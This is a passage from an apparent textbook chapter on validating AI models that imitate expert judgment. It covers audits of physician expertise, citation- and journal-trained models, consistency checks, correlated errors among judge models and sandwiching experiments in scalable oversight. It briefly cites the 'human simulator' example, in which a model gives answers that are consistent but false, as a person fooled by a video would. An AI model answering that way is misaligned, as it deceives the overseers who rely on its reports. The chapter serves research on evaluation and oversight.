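Outcomes can also reveal whether experts know something that a model imitating them could never learn from its inputs. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) looked for such knowledge in the records of 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians had decided whether to admit each patient. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates the risk from nine inputs, including pulse, blood pressure and the results of two blood tests.

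The researchers counted admission as the right decision if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients met at least one of these criteria. The table compares the physicians with two rules based on the score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
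| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Both rules were more accurate than the physicians, who preferred to admit many patients unnecessarily rather than send one home to bleed. But a less accurate expert may still know something the formula doesn't. The test for this has three steps:

1. Pair up patients who have the same values on all nine inputs.
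2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the physicians' two decisions, then count the errors across all pairs.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how often the shuffled decisions are as accurate as the real ones.

If the physicians relied only on the nine inputs, which of two matching patients they admitted would be a matter of chance. Swapping the two decisions would then remove errors as often as it added them. A swap changes the number of errors only if the physicians admitted just one of the pair and just one needed admission. This was true of 44 of 1,000 pairs, and the physicians had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. The probability of a result at least that good by chance is about 1 in 18 billion.

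In those 44 pairs the physicians made 84 correct decisions out of 88, compared with the 44 expected by chance. Their extra knowledge therefore added 40 correct decisions among 2,000 patients, or two percentage points of accuracy, which is much less than the 24-point gap between the physicians and the most accurate rule. But a model that imitates the physicians using only the nine inputs can't distinguish the patients in a pair, so it would lose this knowledge no matter how many decisions it was trained on.

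This is stronger evidence than a positive *C* in Goldberg's formula, which might only mean that an expert combined the inputs in a way that a weighted sum misses. Alur and colleagues' test rules out that explanation for every way of combining the inputs. It doesn't identify what the physicians knew, but they may have asked about blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and are not part of the score. An imitator given the physicians' notes might recover some of this knowledge, and researchers could repeat the test with the notes as inputs. But matching patients become harder to find as the inputs grow more detailed.

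Another possible explanation is that admission itself made patients more likely to seem to have needed admission, since only admitted patients could have an urgent procedure in the hospital. Alur and colleagues think this is a limited problem, because a separate specialist usually decided on the procedure and because they counted patients who went home and came back. They acknowledge that the test doesn't account for decisions that affect the outcome.

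### Models trained on publication decisions

Research ideas can't be checked with a test like a biopsy, and TASTE relied on researchers' opinions of proposals. Two studies from 2026 instead used existing records of which journals published scientists' papers and how often other papers cited them.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested whether a model could use a research idea to predict the prestige of the journal that published it. With help from other experts, they sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. In each field, they trained models on between 2,094 and 5,593 pitches labeled by tier. The test pitches came from articles published after June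 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Two leading general models that were only prompted averaged 31% and 34% across the fields. In management, the researchers also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

| Judge of the management pitches | Accuracy |
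|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Average of 11 leading models | 31.1% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

The comparison with experts is not quite even, because the model was trained on thousands of examples of the exact label it had to predict, while the experts relied on their own sense of the field. Each pitch also had only about three expert ratings, and the majority-vote figure excludes 31 of the 120 pitches because the vote was tied.

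The labels are the decisions of editors and reviewers, so high accuracy shows that a model agrees with a field's journals. Gong and colleagues call the tiers a proxy for a field's evaluation, not a measure of merit. Every article had also been published somewhere, so the results don't show how the models would judge ideas that no journal accepted. Many of the ideas given to a screening tool would be of that kind.

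A model might also learn which topics each journal favors without learning to judge ideas. Gong and colleagues argue against this, noting that the same models scored near chance before training. But training may have taught them which topics go with which tier.

Three further tests show how the models coped with distribution shift:

- *Another field.* A version of GPT-4.1 trained on management was right on 55.0% of management pitches but averaged 37.9% in the other seven fields.
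- *Shorter pitches.* When the researchers cut the pitches to brief statements of the idea, this model's accuracy fell to 49.2%. The much smaller GPT-4.1 nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.
- *Older decisions.* A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 was right on 46.7% of the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for one trained on newer articles. It predicted the top tier about 50% too often, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards.

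Within their own fields, the models were much more accurate when they were confident, averaging 94.6% on the 10% of pitches where they were most confident. Gong and colleagues suggest letting a model handle such cases and sending the rest to people. Accuracy dropped outside the models' own fields, which is a reason to check that confidence scores still predict accuracy there before relying on them.

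### Models trained on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a language model to judge papers. From 2.1 million papers on the preprint server arXiv, they built 720,341 pairs from the same subfield and a similar date, in which one paper had clearly more citations. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one, and it was rewarded for picking the paper with more citations.

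They tested each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model was right both times, so independent guesses would score 25%. The table gives results for their best model, built on the open model Qwen3-30B.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
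| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test, so the trained model's lead could easily be due to chance. The trained model's improvement over the original Qwen model is much better established. The third row is the best evidence that this improvement did not come from remembering papers, because the papers in that row appeared after the original model's release. The improvement in biology, a field absent from the training data, was smaller and could be due to chance.

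These comparisons are also easier than those a funder would face. In the first test, one paper in each pair had at least 32 more citations than the other, and at least twice as many. For the conference test, the researchers kept only papers whose review scores were near the top or bottom, and only if the reviewers were fairly confident and agreed well.

Tong and colleagues define good taste as recognizing long-term impact, but they counted the 2025 papers' citations in July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after publication. The test therefore shows that the model can predict early attention. They acknowledge that some papers become influential only after a slow start.

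The researchers then used a smaller trained judge as a reward model to train another model to propose research ideas. Three leading language models compared its ideas from before and after training, and picked the later ones 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so they have no citations. The three models' majority vote had predicted citations for published papers with 84.4% accuracy. But ideas written to score well with a citation predictor are a different kind of case, and no outcomes show whether the three models can judge them.

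### Whether the outcome measures the right thing

Even a perfect record of outcomes can measure something different from what the experts were asked to judge. A biopsy shows whether tissue is cancerous, but the purpose of screening is to prevent suffering and death. In the Danish study, 207 of the 2,033 cancers had not invaded the surrounding tissue, and some of these might never have done so. A radiologist who decided to leave such a growth alone could be making the right decision for the patient, yet a comparison with the biopsy would count it as an error. This is one reason MASAI's researchers counted invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers separately. There were fewer of each in the AI group, though the numbers were small.

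A poor proxy can also introduce a bias that the experts did not have. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which Obermeyer and others examined a program that used patients' predicted health costs to decide who needed extra care. In the US, Black patients often cost less to treat than white patients who are equally ill. A model that predicted costs accurately could therefore put a healthier white patient ahead of a sicker Black one.

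Gong and colleagues criticize citations as a measure of research because they partly reflect the prestige of the journal and the authors' connections. They also note that models trained on journal tiers may inherit reviewers' preference for incremental work and established ideas. A very original proposal could then score badly on both measures.

One way to check a proxy is to see whether a conclusion still holds when a different proxy is used. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labeled 1,099 research proposals, taken from papers submitted to a machine learning conference, by the reviewers' scores for soundness. Those reviewers had read the full papers, including results that the proposals left out, so 12 researchers also judged 327 of the proposals without seeing any results.

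On average, 12 language models approved 74.0% of the proposals that reviewers had scored as unsound and 64.8% of those labeled unsound by researchers who saw only the proposals. The two figures cover different sets of proposals, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with the labels. The models approved far too many unsound proposals by either standard, though both standards rely on expert opinion.

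### Judgments that change the outcome

People act on expert judgments, and their actions can make a correct judgment look wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that when a social worker visits a family after a call to a child abuse hotline, the visit may reduce the risk. Suppose call workers order visits to 100 families, and without a visit a child would come to harm in 60 of them. If the visits prevent half of this harm, only 30 families will have harm on record. The call workers will appear to have been right about 30% of the families when they were right about 60%. A model trained on these records would underestimate the risk, and an agency that followed it might stop visits that keep children safe.

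Acting on a judgment can also make it come true. When doctors decide whether to continue life support for a patient in a coma, they may predict whether the patient will recover. If they expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct, even if the patient could have recovered. A model that imitates these doctors would also appear highly accurate.

Publication can work in the same way, because an article in a leading journal gets more readers, and so probably more citations, than it would have elsewhere. Higher citation counts for articles in top journals are therefore only weak evidence that the editors chose the best work. A widely used citation predictor could also increase citations to the papers it rated highly, because researchers might read and build on them.

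Running a model silently, as Kelly and colleagues did in London, keeps its judgments from affecting the outcomes, but the radiologists' decisions still affect who gets a diagnosis and when. With randomization, researchers can also compare what happens when people act on the model's judgments with what happens when they don't. A research funder could fund a few proposals at random, including some that its model had ranked low. It would then learn how those projects turned out, although that might take years and the funder would still have to decide what counts as success.

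## Consistency tests and agreement among models

Consistency tests look for contradictions among a model's own answers. For example, if a model gives a soccer team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage, at least one of these forecasts is wrong, because a team can't win without getting past the group stage. We can detect the error without asking an expert or waiting for the matches. Related methods compare the answers of several models.

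### Relations that the true answers must satisfy

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define a consistency test by two relations that people can verify. Whenever the relation *P* holds among some inputs, the relation *Q* must hold among their true answers, even if nobody knows those answers. A model *f* is consistent if, for all inputs,

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) implies *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

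In the soccer example, *P* is that the first event can't happen without the second, and *Q* is that the first event is no more probable than the second.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" proposes a way to test models that are better than any available expert. Chess programs are its clearest case. No person can reliably correct a top program's rating of a position, but a beginner can see that rotating the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. The table gives results for Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

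| Change that should not matter | Positions | Rating moved by more than 0.25 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's own recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then gave Black no chance after that move. Fluri and colleagues also found that random testing misses many failures. When they used a search that evolved positions to make the ratings as inconsistent as possible, the share of positions whose ratings differed by more than 0.25 rose from 0.4% to about 1%.

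The language models of 2023 were much less consistent. The next table shows how often two of them strongly violated four rules when forecasting events. A strong violation scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 31% | 13% |
| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42% | 16% |
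| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

Random variation between runs could explain less than a fifth of the strong violations.

To test legal decisions, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. A second model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When the researchers reworded the fact to which this model gave the most weight, it reversed half of its "no violation" predictions but only 7% of its "violation" predictions.

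### What a violation proves, and what a pass proves

If a model's answers fail a consistency test, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. When a judge model compares two responses, this gives a lower limit on its error rate. Suppose the judge sees every pair in both orders and changes its choice on a share *d* of the pairs. If one response in each pair is better, exactly one of the judge's two verdicts is wrong on each pair where it changes its choice. Its error rate over both orders is therefore at least *d*/2. For example, a judge that changes its choice on 20% of pairs is wrong in at least 10% of its verdicts.

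A judge can pass a consistency test however high its error rate is. One that always picked the worse answer would never change its choice, so it would get a perfect score.

A model can pass many consistency tests while ignoring its inputs. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules of probability as tests. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance satisfies seven of them. For example, its forecasts for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%, and rewording a question never changes its answer. It fails the other three, including the rule that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. That would require 0.5 to equal 0.5 × 0.5.

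False answers can also be consistent with each other. The human simulator in the diamond example answers as a person fooled by the video would. If it wrongly answers that the diamond is in the vault, it will also answer that nobody has taken it. These answers don't contradict each other, so only evidence from outside them can expose the mistake.

Failing a consistency test counts against a model's validity, but not necessarily against its fidelity to the experts. Libby's loan officers sometimes contradicted themselves when they saw the same firm twice, so an exact copy of their behavior would fail a test of repeatability.

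### Consistency compared with accuracy

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy on forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The events all happened after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the outcomes from it. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning a US presidential election, the trader can bet against both and make money whichever party wins. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for events that happened and 0 for those that did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

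Among eight language models, tested with and without step-by-step reasoning on questions that resolved in mid-2024, more consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores. For some tests, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation across forecasters was above 0.9, while other tests gave little information. A forecaster that always answers 50% would fail the conditional-probability tests, which may be one reason they are informative.

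This correlation may help someone choose among forecasters before any question resolves. But a more capable model may do better at both, so making a forecaster more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by building a forecaster that adjusted its answers until a trader could no longer profit from certain contradictions. The forecaster did better on the tests they targeted, but not on other tests or in accuracy. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the rule about opposites fell from 11% to 3%, but strong violations from rewording rose from 13% to 17%.

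Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, repeated the comparison with a newer system, GPT-5.1 with access to news searches, and found that it was still inconsistent. The probabilities it gave to an event and its opposite typically added up to a total roughly 20 percentage points away from 100%. The researchers tested several ways of correcting this on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. Each question came with a group of related ones, such as its opposite or a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen.

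| Correction | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "must add up to 100%" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model to reconcile the forecasts | 4.0% worse | −100% |
| Move to the nearest consistent set of forecasts | 2.8% better | −100% |
| Average ten separate runs | 6.6% better | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts and the reasoning behind them | 9.3% better | −86% |

Two of the corrections removed every violation, and one of those made the forecasts less accurate. To see why, suppose the forecasts for an event and its opposite are 70% and 50%. We could change them to 70% and 30%, 50% and 50%, or 60% and 40%. All three pairs are consistent, so the rule doesn't determine which is closest to the truth. The reasoning behind each forecast might help, for example by showing that one search missed an important article. When Yuan and colleagues hid the reasoning from their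 trained model, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. They had trained the model on the outcomes of earlier questions, so its gain in accuracy did not come from consistency alone.

### Twenty-one judge models

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judge models from nine providers compare pairs of answers from three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench's labels are people's preferences, so agreement with them measures fidelity. JudgeBench's labels mark which answer is objectively correct, so agreement with them measures validity. RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

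On MT-Bench, the judges matched people's preferences on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 33 to 42 points below its percentage agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance, but much of it probably comes from ties. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties, while the kappas appear to include them. Chance alone would probably produce a smaller gap. If people and judges used MT-Bench's three labels (first answer better, second answer better, or tie) equally often, they would agree on a third of comparisons by chance, and the best judge's 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77 rather than 0.51. On RewardBench, where one answer is always labeled better, the average gap was only about ten points.

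A judge's rank depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Part of this movement is noise, because the kappas on MT-Bench were so close together that a tiny difference could move a judge several places. But the kappas on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama's was 0.28. Llama matched people's preferences almost as well as the best judges did, so validating it only on preferences would not have revealed that it was poor at recognizing the correct answer.

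Two judges gave nearly the same verdicts every time but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability score of 0.992 out of 1, and it favored one position in about 69% of its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and favored one position in about 63%. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so running a judge several times can't reveal this bias.

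Swapping the order of two answers can show that a judge is unreliable without any expert labels. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B changed its choice on 37% of pairs when the answers were swapped. One of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 18% of all its verdicts were wrong. This minimum was only half the true error rate, which was about 36% in the benchmark's original order.

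A judge can also be sensitive to the order of the answers without favoring either position overall. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini favored one position in only 51% of its verdicts, but it changed its choice on 14% of pairs when the answers were swapped. Reporting only the average preference for a position would hide these changes because they go in both directions. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so those models might do better in normal use.

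### Changes that should matter

Tests that swap or reword answers check whether a judge keeps its verdict when it should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether judges change their verdict when they should, and proves that neither property guarantees the other. For example, a judge that gives every case the same verdict passes every test of the first kind but fails every test of the second.

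The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. If a study supports the claim "the drug may reduce pain in adults", changing "adults" to "adults and children" makes the claim broader, and removing "may" makes it stronger. A good judge should notice either change but ignore changes in formatting or word order.

Three people labeled 478 pairs of original and edited sentences without knowing which sentence was the original. The researchers kept 246 edits that a majority thought made the claim go too far and 96 that a majority thought made no difference. Each judge scored the sentences, and the researchers chose a cutoff for each judge that kept its verdict the same on at least 90% of the edits that made no difference.

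At these cutoffs, the seven judges held steady on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but responded to only 31.9% of the relevant ones. They responded to 38% of the edits that made a claim broader, 26% of those that made it stronger, and 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may", the lowest rate for any type of relevant edit. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest response rate to relevant edits, at 56%, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 9%. Most of the seven are small or inexpensive models, so these figures may not describe the strongest judges. A judge that scores on a coarse scale might also detect a small change without changing its score.

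Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in the benchmarks that people use to validate judges. They trained simple programs to compare two answers using only surface features, such as length and punctuation. On MT-Bench, such a program picked the answer people preferred in 67% of pairs. A judge that matches people on 80% of comparisons may therefore get much of its score from features that have little to do with quality. RewardBench's designers tried to keep long answers from winning but overcorrected, so picking the shorter answer is right on 60% of pairs.

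### When two models agree

Comparing two models' answers is a kind of consistency test, because a case has the same right answer whichever model judges it. If two models are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no cases, how often they agree depends on how many mistakes they share.

| Cases both get wrong | Cases on which they agree | Accuracy where they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no shared mistakes) | 60% | 100% |
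| 4% (independent mistakes) | 68% | 94% |
| 10% (half of each model's mistakes) | 80% | 88% |
| 20% (identical mistakes) | 100% | 80% |

The more often these two models agree, the weaker each agreement is as evidence that their answer is right. An answer they both give is right 94% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but the second model adds no evidence if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

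In practice we see only how often the two models agree. Suppose they agree on 80% of cases. On the other 20%, exactly one model is wrong, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Where they agree, they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time, so their average error rate across all cases could be anything from 10% to 90%.

With a third model, it's possible to solve for accuracy by assuming that mistakes are independent. If models *i* and *j* are right on shares *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ of the cases, they agree on a share

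*a* = *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *p*ⱼ),

which we can rearrange as

2*a* − 1 = (2*p*ᵢ − 1)(2*p*ⱼ − 1).

Three models make three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 68% of cases, then (2*p* − 1)² = 0.36, which gives an accuracy of 80%, or 20% if models can be worse than guessing. But suppose each pair shares half of its mistakes, as in the third row of the table. Every pair then agrees on 80% of cases, and the same calculation gives an accuracy of 89%, although the true figure is still 80%.

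The error can be larger with real models. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues tested a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene in *Evaluating Multiple Models Using Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2025). The method assumes that, among cases with the same true answer, models make mistakes independently of one another. They applied it to classifiers that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit, using 20 labeled patients and 1,000 unlabeled ones. Its estimates of the classifiers' accuracy were off by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with 7 points for estimates based on the 20 labeled patients alone.

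### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement without assuming independent mistakes. They measured how often pairs of neural networks agreed, using large collections of networks trained on the same task, both on ordinary test cases and on cases from a different source. When each pair's agreement on one set was plotted against its agreement on the other, the points fell along a straight line for many kinds of distribution shift. The networks' accuracies, plotted the same way, fell along almost the same line.

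The line appears after a rescaling with the function Φ⁻¹, which converts a share into the corresponding position on a bell curve:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on target cases) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on labeled cases) + *b*.

Measuring agreement takes no labels, so anyone with several networks can estimate *a* and *b* from their agreement, then use the formula to predict a network's accuracy on unlabeled cases from its accuracy on labeled ones. In one test, the researchers used networks trained on ordinary photographs and added artificial fog to the target images. The agreement line had *a* = 0.870 and *b* = −0.239, so the formula predicts 81% accuracy in fog for a network with 90% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The line through the networks' actual accuracies gives 80%.

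Using a refined version of this method, Baek and colleagues estimated accuracy on eight shifts where the points formed a line, with average errors from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On two other shifts, tissue images from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the points did not form a line, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. Users can tell in advance that the method is unreliable in such cases because the agreement points themselves are scattered.

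Some assumption is unavoidable without target labels, and the method assumes that accuracy follows the same line as agreement. The researchers observed this pattern but did not prove it, and the two lines matched only for neural networks. On the foggy images, accuracy for other kinds of classifier fell on one line and agreement on a different one.

The method cannot detect some shifts. If every network began giving the opposite answer to every yes-or-no question, each pair would agree as often as before, but an accuracy of 90% would fall to 10%. Agreement would also stay the same if the right answers changed but the inputs did not.

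Baek and colleagues had at least 50 networks for each shift, more than most users would have. But they also got good results from copies of one network saved at different points in its training, with average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two shifts. The tests mostly involved image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about models that are only prompted to judge.

### A few labels and many scores

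Shanmugam and colleagues developed semi-supervised model evaluation, a method for assessing several classifiers with a few labeled cases and many unlabeled ones. It uses the classifiers' scores, such as a 70% chance of illness, rather than only their yes-or-no answers.

For example, if two classifiers score patients' risk of illness, each patient can be plotted as a point by the two scores. Healthy patients should mostly form one cloud of points and ill patients another. The method estimates the shape of both clouds from all the patients, and the few labeled patients help identify which cloud is which. It can then estimate the chance that any unlabeled patient is ill, and use these chances to estimate how often each classifier is right. Because it models the scores together, it doesn't have to assume that the classifiers make independent mistakes.

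With 20 labels and 1,000 unlabeled cases, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points across five tasks, including predicting hospital admissions and recognizing toxic comments. Estimates from the labels alone were off by about 6 points, and those from the best competing method by 3.4. The advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. With 100 labels, the method's average error on one task, predicting which molecules inhibit a coronavirus, was slightly larger than the error from using the labels alone.

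The method assumes that the labeled and unlabeled cases come from the same source, so it can make a small random audit more precise, but Shanmugam and colleagues leave distribution shift to later work. Mistakes shared by all the classifiers can also make its results wrong. If all the classifiers give low scores to patients with an unusual form of an illness, the method will group those patients with the healthy ones. If that form affects 2% of patients, there is about a 67% chance that none of the 20 labeled patients will have it.

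### Trying out both labels

Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *SUDO*, designed a method for medical AI systems that face both missing labels and distribution shift. It uses agreement in an unusual way. It doesn't compare the answers of existing models, but asks which provisional labels fit best with the labels we already have. For a system that predicts whether a skin lesion is malignant, it works as follows:

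1. Take a group of unlabeled images to which the system gave similar scores, such as a 20% to 30% chance of cancer.
2. Label them all "malignant" and train a small classifier to distinguish them from labeled benign images.
3. Label them all "benign" instead and train another classifier to distinguish them from labeled malignant images.
4. Test both classifiers on other labeled images and subtract one result from the other.

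If most of the group really is malignant, the first classifier learned from mostly correct labels and should do better. If the group is mixed, the two should do about equally well, which suggests that experts should check those predictions.

Kiyasseh and colleagues tried this on 656 skin images, with two systems trained on images from elsewhere. The systems had scored a malignant lesion above a benign one 88% and 92% of the time on familiar images, but did so only 56% and 67% of the time on the new ones. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the two small classifiers still tracked the true share of malignant images in each group, with absolute correlations of 0.84 and 0.76. On tissue images from a new hospital, the correlation was 0.79. These correlations show that the method can order groups of predictions, but they don't measure the error of an accuracy estimate.

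The method assumes that whatever separates malignant from benign lesions in the labeled images also separates them in the new ones. In simulations, it became less useful when the researchers drastically changed how the two classes were distributed. It also needs correct labels for the final test. When the researchers mislabeled half of those cases, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.33. The method can only assess groups of cases, because a classifier can't learn from a single image.

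In one application, the researchers had no labels for the target cases, so they used patients' later survival as a check. An AI system had read cancer patients' notes and predicted how well they could carry out daily activities. Across ten groups of patients, SUDO's results had a correlation of magnitude 0.97 with median survival. Survival depends on many other things, but it is evidence from outside the labels and the models.

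### Correlated errors among judge models

People often combine several judge models and take a majority vote, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. Researchers describe how far this can work with the effective number of judges. If *n* judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of their verdicts is as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

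independent judges. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.36, no number of judges can be worth more than 2.8 independent ones.

Three studies measured this on labeled cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used cases in which a judge might have to recognize a contradiction, *SynthAVE* (2026) used product descriptions from online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used pairs of answers.

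| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.21 | 3.5 |

Combining judges can still help, as in *SynthAVE*, where the panel was more accurate than any of its members. But its 21 judges included several versions from the same model families, and these extra versions added little. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so using different families makes errors less correlated but not independent.

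Asking one model several times helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that on one benchmark, errors in repeated runs of the same model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Estimates of the accuracy of a panel's majority vote were typically off by about 8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, and by less than 1 point when they accounted for the correlation.

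Ignoring the correlation can also make a small difference between two sets of answers look well established. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared two ways of testing whether judges preferred one set to the other, using samples of 100 pairs of answers. Counting every judge's vote as a separate observation gave a significant difference in 79% of samples, while counting each pair once gave one in 52%.

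Unanimous verdicts are less trustworthy than they appear for the same reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were right on 290 of about 1,000 cases, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one case. Unanimity is still useful evidence, since a unanimous verdict would have been right 85% of the time even if all nine judges gave the same wrong answer on each of the 51 cases.

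We can't measure how correlated the models' errors are without labels, because we need the right answers to identify the errors. The correlation may be higher on target cases than on labeled ones, for example if an unfamiliar kind of case misleads every model in the same way. Where experts can judge the target cases, they should therefore check some unanimous verdicts as well as the disagreements. If 15% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 50 of them would almost certainly contain at least one mistake.

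## Experiments that withhold known answers

Experts can't label cases that are too hard for them, and models that agree on such cases may all be wrong. Researchers can still study how to supervise models on hard cases by simulating them. They choose a task whose answers they know, hide the answers from the supervisors and the model during training, and use the answers only for scoring.

These experiments test the imitator on cases that its supervisors can't judge reliably because they lack the knowledge or the time. If the hidden answers are correct, the score measures how valid the imitator's judgments are on cases the supervisors couldn't have checked themselves. An ordinary held-out set doesn't measure this, because it hides labels only from the imitator, and the experts were able to judge every case in it.

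### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, proposed a way to study it that researchers now call sandwiching. The model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and the experts only score the results at the end. Cotra's example was getting good medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or a medical text.

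Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simple version with two sets of multiple-choice questions, using published answers in place of experts. MMLU has exam questions, many on specialized subjects. QuALITY has questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. They could chat with an AI assistant that had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

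| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone, but two features of the experiment made success easier. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which approaches worked, although their accuracy barely improved from the first half of the work to the second. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best of the five participants on each task. Those two people scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, so they were not the non-experts that sandwiching requires. They were also the people the model was least likely to help.

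The participants were also overconfident, which only the answer key revealed. On MMLU, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. At 99% confidence, they should have made about one mistake, but they made about 16.

### Accepting the model's answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined this experiment's transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation for much of the MMLU result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

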